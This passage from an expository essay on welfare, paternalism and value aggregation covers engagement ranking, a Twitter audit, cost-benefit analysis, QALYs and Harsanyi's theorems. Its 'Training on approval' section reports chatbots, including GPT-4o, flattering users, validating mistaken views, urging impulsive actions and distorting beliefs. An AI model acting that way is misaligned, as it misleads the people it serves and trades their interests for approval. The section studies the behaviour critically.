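Suppose a diner always picks fruit when she orders a day ahead but takes cake when she walks past the counter. Her choices conflict, and economists disagree about how to treat them.

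Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein would put the fruit where the diner sees it first. In *Nudge* (2008) they recommend arranging choices so that people end up better off by their own judgement, while every option stays open and costs the same. They point out that a canteen has to display its food in some order, so it can't avoid influencing its customers. The argument is strong where some arrangement is unavoidable, as with the default in a pension scheme. But the designer must still know which of the diner's two choices expresses her own judgement, and can too easily assume that it is the healthier one.

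Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out a more cautious rule in 2009. One option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available:

x is better than y if, in every situation where both are available, the person does not choose y

Neither fruit nor cake is better for the diner by this rule. If she never chooses to go hungry when she could have fruit or cake, both are better than going hungry. Economists can apply the rule without making any claim about her hidden preferences, but the more inconsistent people's choices are, the fewer options it can rank. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices that people made by mistake, for example because they misread a label. That makes the ranking more complete, but somebody must again decide which choices were mistakes.

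Robert Sugden rejects the search for the diner's true preference. He argues that behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose wishes are distorted by psychological errors, and that psychology gives little reason to think such an agent exists. He proposes that people have an interest in opportunity, which means being able to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. On this view, the canteen should sell both. One objection is that the party guest would have been better off with fewer crisps within reach. A defender can reply that a shop may also sell lockable biscuit tins, so people who want to restrict their own choices can buy a way to do so.

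Sugden's proposal is more convincing as advice to a market regulator than as an account of what is good for the diner, since she may have every opportunity and still regret choosing the cake. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is a better account of that, if one accepts that it leaves some options unranked, but neither determines what the canteen should put first.

### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a competent adult's own good is never a sufficient reason for compulsion. He did allow intervention when someone is unaware of a danger. If a man starts to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. Mill held that once the man knows the danger, he should decide for himself whether to cross.

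A theory of well-being does not settle who should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very elitist view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalism. Friendship might be good for a recluse, but that alone would not entitle her doctor to enrol her in a club. She may know things about herself that he doesn't, and living by her own decisions may itself be part of a good life. Many people would add that the decision is hers even if she is wrong. A planner whose objective is her well-being therefore also needs a constraint, such as requiring her consent.

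Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. A default that people can easily refuse interferes much less than a ban, but only if they notice it. The nudges that interfere least are the ones people choose for themselves, such as the break reminders that some platforms let users add to their feeds.

### When more use means less benefit

Most large platforms rank content by engagement, meaning how much users click, watch and reply. Kleinberg and colleagues ask what would happen if a platform wanted to benefit its users but could observe only how long they stayed.

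Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and count only the reflective self's benefit. The user views items one after another, and after each one the reflective self stays interested with probability q. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average. Viewing an item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item hooks the impulsive self and the user views the next one without deciding to.

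A visit therefore has a part that the user wants, with an average length of 1/(1 − q) items, and then an unwanted part with an average length of p/(1 − p). This gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If, for example, q = 0.8, v = 3 and W = 1, the user wants five items on average and gains 2 from each after allowing for the lost time.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
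|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, viewing triples and the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond p = 10/11, the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user quits. The platform would see viewing rise steadily and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the feed that maximises viewing leaves the user no better off than staying away.

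More use can also mean more benefit. If the platform makes its content better and p stays at zero, viewing and benefit rise together. Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. If v is 3 + p in the example, benefit peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55, but viewing keeps growing until p is about 0.94, by which point the benefit has gone. The length of visits alone does not show whether benefit is rising or falling. Engagement is a fair guide to benefit when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all the content has roughly equal value.

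Surveys can help distinguish content that users value from content they just find hard to stop consuming. If users report more satisfaction after longer visits, the content is probably the first kind. A platform could also ask users how much of their time on it they regret, but minimising regret would be a poor objective because people who never visit have nothing to regret.

The model shows that a well-meaning platform can harm its users, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which Sugden disputes. Someone who plans too much work and is glad of the distraction might dispute it too.

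### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from a real platform, Twitter (now X). In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the difference the engagement ranking made, in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings ordinarily vary.

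| What participants rated | Engagement ranking compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Yet participants valued the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and valued its political tweets less. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, though a little happier as well.

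Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Using hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets removed most of this problem, but that rule adds a judgement about society to the user's preferences.

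The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the audit covered only a short period. It compared two kinds of preference and did not measure well-being directly. It is good evidence that, for political content, users' clicks diverge from their considered wishes, but much weaker evidence about which of the two better tracks what is good for them.

### Training on approval

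Asking people whether they liked something does not solve the problem either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers train such models by rewarding some responses over others, and that this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

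Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, began to withdraw it within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when test results were good. It's unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

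Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Results for newer models may differ.

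The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

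These results show that approval can reward bad advice, but they don't prove that each participant was worse off. Some may have been in the right, and an apology partly benefits the other person. The two other experiments avoid the first problem by using invented situations based on posts where the Reddit community had blamed the writer, and their effects were larger. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so the critical chatbot may have caused some of the difference.

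Better-informed users might not be much safer. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person wrote it. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but this didn't reduce the influence of its flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. The team searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, judge moral questions for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate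 or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. But most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged expressed no regret, so a platform that relied on regret to detect harm would miss them.

An assistant that aims at what is good for users instead of what they approve of risks substituting its own values for theirs. Sharma and colleagues warn that this can also disempower people, however good the AI's intentions. They don't object to all deference, and suggest that this high approval may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But an assistant can stop flattering people without taking over their decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. A chatbot could describe that point of view and leave the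 user to decide whether to apologise.

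## Whether different values can be put on one scale

Knowing what is good for a person is not always enough to choose between options that offer different goods. For example, someone may have to choose between a job that pays well and one that leaves more time for friends. The clinic's planners had a similar difficulty in choosing w, the weight for visits by people with no other clinic. Many philosophers doubt that there is always a correct number to find, though the planners may have assumed there was one.

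Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable if they have no true ranking, known or unknown. Reiff (2014) explains that options can be compared without a common scale, because comparison requires only an order. For example, someone can be sure that porridge is a better breakfast than cereal without knowing how much better. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options "incommensurable" only if neither is better and they are not equally good.

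Adding values together takes a common unit, but picking the best option takes only a ranking. Incomparability is therefore the bigger threat to optimisation.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the argument behind this thought. With Raz's careers and a pay rise of $1,000, it runs:

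1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not related as better, worse or equally good.

The third premise rules out equality. If the careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra $1,000 would make one career better than the other.

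Few people dispute the second premise. Critics usually attack the first and third by suggesting that one career is better but we can't tell which. An extra $1,000 would not remove that ignorance. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is less plausible, in which you taste a sharp cup of coffee and a fragrant cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You have tried both drinks, so it is hard to see what you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee may fade before you taste the tea, and Chang answers that you could compare two dresses side by side instead.

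Nobody has the same authority about which career is better. For this kind of case, Chang gives the example of a hiring committee that studies two candidates' writings at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and does not merely lack evidence that one candidate is more talented. This reply is weaker because a careful committee can still be wrong.

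Her other version does not depend on judging any particular pair. The legal career is worse than the musical one if the lawyer's pay is low enough, and better if it is high enough. But a single dollar surely can't turn it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it must be neither. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because 50 cents more would then make the legal career better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. The weak point is the claim about a single dollar, which resembles the claim that losing one hair never makes anyone bald. That claim leads to absurd results when applied repeatedly.

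### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, states this as the view that it is false that one career is better than the other, worse than it or equal to it. There are reasons for both careers, and the person may choose either. Raz also thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that people who would exchange companionship for money are not capable of companionship, though they may have fulfilling lives of another kind. He did not infer that companionship is worth more than money.

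Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds, but she denies that the options are therefore incomparable. She thinks they may be related in a fourth way, which she calls "on a par". Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a long line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the line, such a small difference cannot make him incomparable with the next. We can therefore work back up the line and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

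John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that cases like these show only that "better" is a vague word. Some purplish reds are neither definitely redder than a certain orange nor definitely not redder, and some careers are borderline cases of "better" in the same way. He once relied on a general principle about comparisons but now concedes that it has counterexamples. His main argument uses a puzzle about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French in Britain.

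Suppose that on Monday the student could travel by a fairly safe route but stays. On Tuesday only a dangerous route remains, and he takes it, although he could have had the safe journey. If staying was neither better nor worse than either journey, both choices were permissible. If "better" is merely vague, then however we make it precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. One of his choices was therefore wrong, although there may be no answer to which.

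Chang's work suggests another solution, that the student may commit himself to his mother by staying on Monday and so give himself a new reason to stay on Tuesday. Broome replies that people can also drift into a decision without committing themselves. Chang also argues against the vagueness view, on the grounds that an arbitrary ruling can settle a borderline case of baldness but would leave open how the options compare in a hard case.

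Vagueness seems the simplest of the three explanations, because people already accept that "better" has borderline cases. It is also the easiest for the clinic's planners to use, because they could ask which values of w are reasonable instead of looking for one exact value. If every reasonable w lies between 2.6 and 3.4, the junction is the best site whichever value they pick. If the range is 2 to 3, they can't settle the choice between the town and the junction, but they can rule out the valley.

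### The Pareto frontier and weighted sums

Planners can discard some options without setting any weights. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other option does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. This applies the idea of Pareto optimality to goals instead of people. A fourth clinic site with 5,000 visits, 2,500 of them by people with no other clinic, would not be on the frontier, because the junction does better on both goals.

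The usual way to choose from the frontier is a weighted sum, which multiplies the score on each goal by a weight and adds the results. The weights set how much of one goal is worth giving up for some of another, so choosing them is a value judgement. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because their effect depends on the units. If the planners add each site's two visit counts, the town scores highest, with 10,000. If they first rescale each count so that the worst site scores 0 and the best scores 1, the junction scores highest, with 1.11, while the other two score 1. The rescaling amounts to setting w at about 2.8 without anyone having chosen that value.

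A weighted sum can also prevent an option from being chosen, whatever the weights. Suppose a council scores three land-use plans for wildlife and sport, and gives wildlife a weight of k and sport a weight of 1 − k.

| Plan | Wildlife | Sport | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature reserve | 10 | 0 | 10k |
| Sports ground | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10k |
| Shared park | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If k is at least 0.5, the reserve scores 5 or more, and if k is lower, the sports ground scores more than 5. The park, which is the balanced plan, always scores 4, so no weights select it even though it is on the frontier. If the park scored 6 on both goals, it would win whenever k was between 0.4 and 0.6.

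Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores mean. If every point is worth the same, the park is worse, with eight points in total against ten for each of the other plans. But if the first few points on each goal matter most, the council should adjust the scores before adding them. Taking square roots, for example, gives the park 2 + 2 = 4 and each of the other plans about 3.2. The council could also choose the plan whose lower score is highest, which is again the park. If the council had two such sites, however, it could make one a reserve and the other a sports ground, which would give it ten points on each goal, compared with eight from two parks.

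### Good enough, or strictly in order

Two other methods avoid exchange rates. Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If the council requires at least 3 points on each goal, only the park qualifies. Some philosophers think settling for a moderate amount can express a virtue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, while others accept satisficing only as a way to save effort or do better later. Satisficing is hard to justify when a better option is available and has no added drawbacks. The thresholds are also value judgements. If the council required 5 points on each goal, no plan would pass.

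The other method ranks the goals in strict order and uses the second only to break ties on the first. This suits cases where one goal outweighs any amount of the other. Such cases are rare. If the planners gave first priority to visits by people with no other clinic, they would choose the valley even if it had 3,001 of these visits, one more than the junction, and 2,000 fewer visits in total. A threshold is often a better way to express such a priority, because it lets the second goal count once the first has reached an adequate level.

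### Money as the common unit

Cost-benefit analysis converts gains and losses into money. Analysts usually value a gain at the most that people would pay for it, and a loss at what they would accept as compensation or pay to avoid it. If the gains exceed the losses, the project passes the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Suppose a bypass is worth £5 million to drivers and costs the people living beside it £3 million in noise and dirt. The drivers could compensate the residents in full and still be £2 million better off.

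The test does not require the drivers to compensate the residents. If they do, the bypass is a Pareto improvement; otherwise, the residents are worse off. Defenders of the test reply that the losers from one project will gain from others, so nearly everyone benefits in the long run. That is plausible when losses fall roughly at random, but not when planners keep building roads through the same poor districts because the land is cheap.

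Analysts price safety with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average the change would prevent one death, and together they would pay:

100,000 × $142 = $14.2 million

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. At that value, a crash barrier that cost $100 million would pass a cost-benefit test if it prevented eight deaths, worth $113.6 million, but not if it prevented seven, worth $99.4 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and does not imply that anyone would agree to die for $14.2 million.

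The most serious objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. If 100 rich commuters would each pay £500 for a shorter drive, and 200 poor villagers could each afford £100 for their only clinic, the drive is valued at £50,000 and the clinic at £20,000, even though the villagers may gain far more. The US Department of Transportation partly avoids this problem by publishing one figure for each year rather than one for each income group. Economists can also give more weight to gains for people on low incomes, but they then have to decide how much distribution should count.

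Economists defend pricing by arguing that people who refuse to set a price still imply one through their choices. Suppose an agency won't put a value on life. It funds a $60 million railway crossing that would prevent three deaths and rejects a $40 million barrier that would prevent five. It has spent $20 million per death prevented after rejecting a project that would have cost $8 million per death prevented. The barrier would have prevented two more deaths and cost $20 million less.

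This is a strong argument for comparing the costs of saving lives, but it does not show that every choice reveals a price. If Raz is right, someone who chooses between incomparable options has not judged either to be worth more. The agency may also have had another reason, such as that the crossing protects children who never chose the risk. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that some goods play such different roles in our thinking that comparing their overall value makes no sense. A woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would think about what she owes her mother and her friend. Chang replies that we sometimes have to make such comparisons anyway. Setting a public budget seems to be one of those occasions, unless it involves a value that nobody may trade at all.

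### Cleaner air without a price

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to put a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. Newsday reports that the agency had estimated that one rule on fine particles (PM2.5) would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent. On 12 January 2026, in its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026).

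The EPA said that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. According to ABC News (2026), the agency would continue to quantify emissions until it was confident enough in its models to put a price on the emissions' effects. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said that not monetising health effects is different from not valuing them.

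Officials can, in principle, weigh a benefit that has no price. But if an analysis compares a rule's total costs and benefits in dollars, a benefit without a dollar value counts as zero. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* disputes the agency's case against its former methods. Uncertainty about how many deaths a rule prevents is a better reason to publish a range of values than to publish none.

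### A common unit for health

Health services often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that does not depend on what patients can pay. One QALY equals one year in full health. Researchers give each state of health a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. If people regard ten years in some state as no better or worse than seven healthy years, its weight is 0.7.

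Suppose patients with a certain disease usually live six more years at a weight of 0.5, which is 3 QALYs. A new medicine would give them ten years at 0.7, which is 7 QALYs. If it costs £100,000 more than the existing treatment, each of the 4 extra QALYs costs £25,000.

In 1990 an Oregon commission ranked about 2,000 procedures to decide which ones Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, should cover. David Hadorn explains that the standard theory is to divide each treatment's cost by its expected health benefit and fund the cheapest gains first, which produces the most health for the budget. The commission's chair later called its first list "disastrous", and CancerNetwork reports that the computer had ranked nappy rash as a top concern.

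In an invented example, a $20 rash cream produces 0.01 QALYs and a $10,000 operation that saves a life produces 4. The cream costs $2,000 per QALY and the operation $2,500, so the cream ranks higher. For the price of one operation, the state could treat 500 rashes and gain 5 QALYs. The arithmetic is correct, but many people don't believe that any number of cured rashes could justify letting someone die. Others would say that this means ignoring hundreds of people because each has only a small problem.

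The list also suffered from poor data, as the chair found that most treatments had no cost-effectiveness figures. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the state's rankings with published estimates. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list. The 1990 list was therefore a poor test of ranking by cost-effectiveness.

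The commission withdrew it and by 1991 had ranked about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments, using evidence, public consultation and its own judgement. Critics accused Oregon of rationing care for the poor. Other states had also rationed care by removing thousands of families from Medicaid, with much less protest. Since 2008, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), the state has started from nine broad categories of care, ranked by priority, with more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease.

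### The disability objection

In August 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's revised plan as inconsistent with the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the ranking relied partly on assessments of quality of life. The objection applies to QALYs generally. Suppose a medicine costs £280,000 per patient and extends life by ten years. It produces 10 QALYs at £28,000 each for patients who would otherwise be in full health, but only 7 QALYs at £40,000 each for patients with a lasting disability weighted at 0.7. The medicine therefore looks like worse value for the disabled patients, even though it treats the same disease and both groups gain the same ten years.

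Defenders of QALYs reply that the weights describe states of health, not the worth of people. That may be their purpose, but it does not help a disabled patient whose treatment falls below the cut-off. A better reply is to take the weights from disabled people, who often rate their lives more highly than others expect. This reduces the gap, but it raises the earlier question of when adapted preferences are a sound guide. Another problem is that if a disability hardly lowers the weight, preventing or curing it produces hardly any QALYs.

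Another solution is to count every extra year of life as a full year, whatever the patient's disability, and use quality weights only for improvements in health. The medicine would then cost £28,000 per year gained for both groups. However, the measure would no longer distinguish a treatment that saves people and leaves them healthy from one that saves them but leaves them in constant pain. For life-saving treatment, this seems a smaller fault than ranking disabled patients lower. Some campaigners want to go further. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, testimony to Oregon's legislature, backed a 2024 bill to stop the state using QALYs in its rankings.

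### NICE's threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether medicines are good value for the health service in England. In April 2026 its standard threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026). The Office of Health Economics' *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* calls this the first increase in 20 years. NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five.

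NICE accepts a higher cost per QALY for some treatments than for others. For very rare diseases, it can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it difficult to develop and test medicines for so few patients. It can also accept a higher price where a disease involves significant health inequalities. These exceptions make the scale more sensitive to other values, but someone still has to decide how much each value is worth in QALYs.

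The general threshold is also partly a political choice. In *Prescription Drugs*, the health minister Baroness Merron (2026) told Parliament that the government had agreed to the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals deal with the United States. NICE could not make the change until ministers directed it to, and it said that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. Patients who need the newly approved medicines will benefit, but if the budget does not grow enough to cover them, other patients' health will suffer. For example, if existing services produce a QALY for £15,000, spending £30,000 on a medicine that produces one QALY means losing two elsewhere.

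## The argument for adding up everyone's well-being

A health service that counts benefits in QALYs adds one patient's gain to another's. Few people ask why, because addition seems so natural here. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person but never explained why, as Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist John Harsanyi offered reasons in papers published in 1953 and 1955. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) consider his work a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

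### The aggregation theorem

Take a fixed group of people and a set of possible outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and everyone accepts the same probabilities. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social preferences, which rank the same lotteries for the group as a whole, satisfy them too.
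3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that the social value of any lottery p is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility, each a is a weight, and b is a constant that does not affect the ranking.

The third premise, Pareto indifference, allows weights of any sign. For example, a society that ranked lotteries by how miserable they made one person would satisfy it. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* therefore also gives a stronger version, in which society must prefer a lottery if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. All the weights can then be positive.

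The axioms are the same four used in von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of C is better than a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of C. The same must hold for any other probability above zero. Continuity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. So even if C is death, a small enough risk of it can be worth taking to get A instead of B.

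Some readers will reject the argument at this point. Completeness fails if Raz is right that two careers can be incomparable. The common choices in Allais's puzzle violate independence.

### Why a sum follows

Suppose Ann and Bob have the same illness, and each may get a cure, partial relief or no treatment. Give a cure a utility of 1 for each of them and no treatment a utility of 0. Ann is indifferent between relief and a 60 per cent chance of a cure, with no treatment otherwise, so relief has a utility of 0.6 for her. Bob would want an 80 per cent chance, so for him it is 0.8. Each cares only about his or her own health. Now compare two ways of using a coin toss:

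| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Both get relief | Neither gets treatment |
| Opposite luck | Only Ann gets relief | Only Bob gets relief |

Ann has an even chance of relief either way, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent, so society must be indifferent too. If the social value of treating neither is set at 0, then half the value of relieving both must equal half the value of relieving Ann alone plus half the value of relieving Bob alone. The value of relieving both is therefore the sum of the values of relieving each alone.

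Next, suppose Bob goes untreated whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between relief and a 60 per cent chance of a cure, and Bob is unaffected, so relieving Ann alone must be worth 0.6 times as much as curing her alone. Call the value of curing only Ann a₁ and that of curing only Bob a₂. Then:

value of relieving both = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof of this kind, using fruit instead of medicine, and explain that it also works for larger groups. The addition comes from expected utility theory, which already adds up the values of possible outcomes. Pareto indifference then extends this addition from possible outcomes to people.

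The coin tosses also show that Pareto indifference is a strong assumption. Ann and Bob are always treated the same when they share their luck, but never when their luck is opposite. Anyone who thinks this difference matters in itself will reject the third premise.

### The impartial observer

In Harsanyi's other argument, an observer compares societies with an equal chance of being any of their members. In his mature version, the observer would also take on that person's tastes, and so would judge Bob's position by Bob's preferences. If the observer maximises expected utility, the best society is the one with the highest average:

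W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

With a fixed number of people, the highest average is also the highest total.

In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) compares this with an earlier version by the economist William Vickrey, whose observer does not know his future income but keeps his own tastes. Mongin doubts that such an observer is impartial enough to make a moral judgement. In Harsanyi's version, not knowing who you will be doesn't obviously mean that you should assign equal odds to being each person. Observers may also disagree about whether it is better to be Ann with relief or Bob with a cure, and so arrive at different sums. Mongin argues that Harsanyi needed all observers to agree on such comparisons but never justified this assumption. He concludes that the argument cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality.

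### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Ann's utility of 0.6 for relief reflects only which gambles she would accept. Suppose we could measure her well-being separately and found it was 0 without treatment, 36 with relief and 100 with a cure. Her utility would then be a tenth of the square root of her well-being. She is cautious, since she prefers a certain 36 to an even chance of 100 or 0.

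If everyone were like Ann, the theorem would imply that we should add up square roots. Two people at 50 would have a total utility of 1.41, while one at 100 and one at 0 would have a total of 1, although total well-being is the same. This is prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off. To get utilitarianism, we must also assume that well-being of 50 for certain is as good for a person as an even chance of 100 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this is implausible at first sight. They suggest that the theorem, combined with impartiality between people, implies that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and that risk neutrality is the least arbitrary one. But they also find it incredible that everyone must share one attitude, so this argument gives the assumption only weak support.

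Greaves replies that there was no separate scale of well-being against which Harsanyi's utilities could be wrong. She imagines people moving cubic boxes of different sizes. One asks whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" means twice the width or twice the volume. Before decision theory, she argues, the meaning of one gain in well-being being twice another was similarly unsettled. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose a scale based on gambles, and on that scale his conclusion follows from his premises. She finds that some other ways to fix the scale, such as counting the steps between degrees of happiness, rest on doubtful assumptions.

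This is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it makes less difference to a planner. Sen would say that the planner adds up the square roots of well-being, and Greaves would say that the same planner adds up well-being, but the choice is the same either way. The practical problem is that the planner's numbers may often not match the utilities in the theorem. For example, a patient's answers might give a state of health a QALY weight of 0.7. Faced with ten years in that state, the same patient might refuse an operation with a 75 per cent chance of ten healthy years and a 25 per cent chance of death, which implies a utility above 0.75.

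Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi in another way. They assume that an observer ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being and can extend this ranking to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's premises. They prove that the well-being numbers must then also be expected-utility numbers, so anyone else who accepts the premises must use a weighted sum of them. Sen could reply that he doubts the assumption about lotteries. If people are as cautious as Ann, the ranking cannot be extended in this way. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, reviews two other answers to Sen and is not persuaded that either succeeds.

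### One kidney and two patients

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967 with an example that used abstract payoffs. In a more concrete version, Ann and Bob need a kidney equally and would benefit from it equally. A doctor can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 |
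| Toss a coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | 1 |

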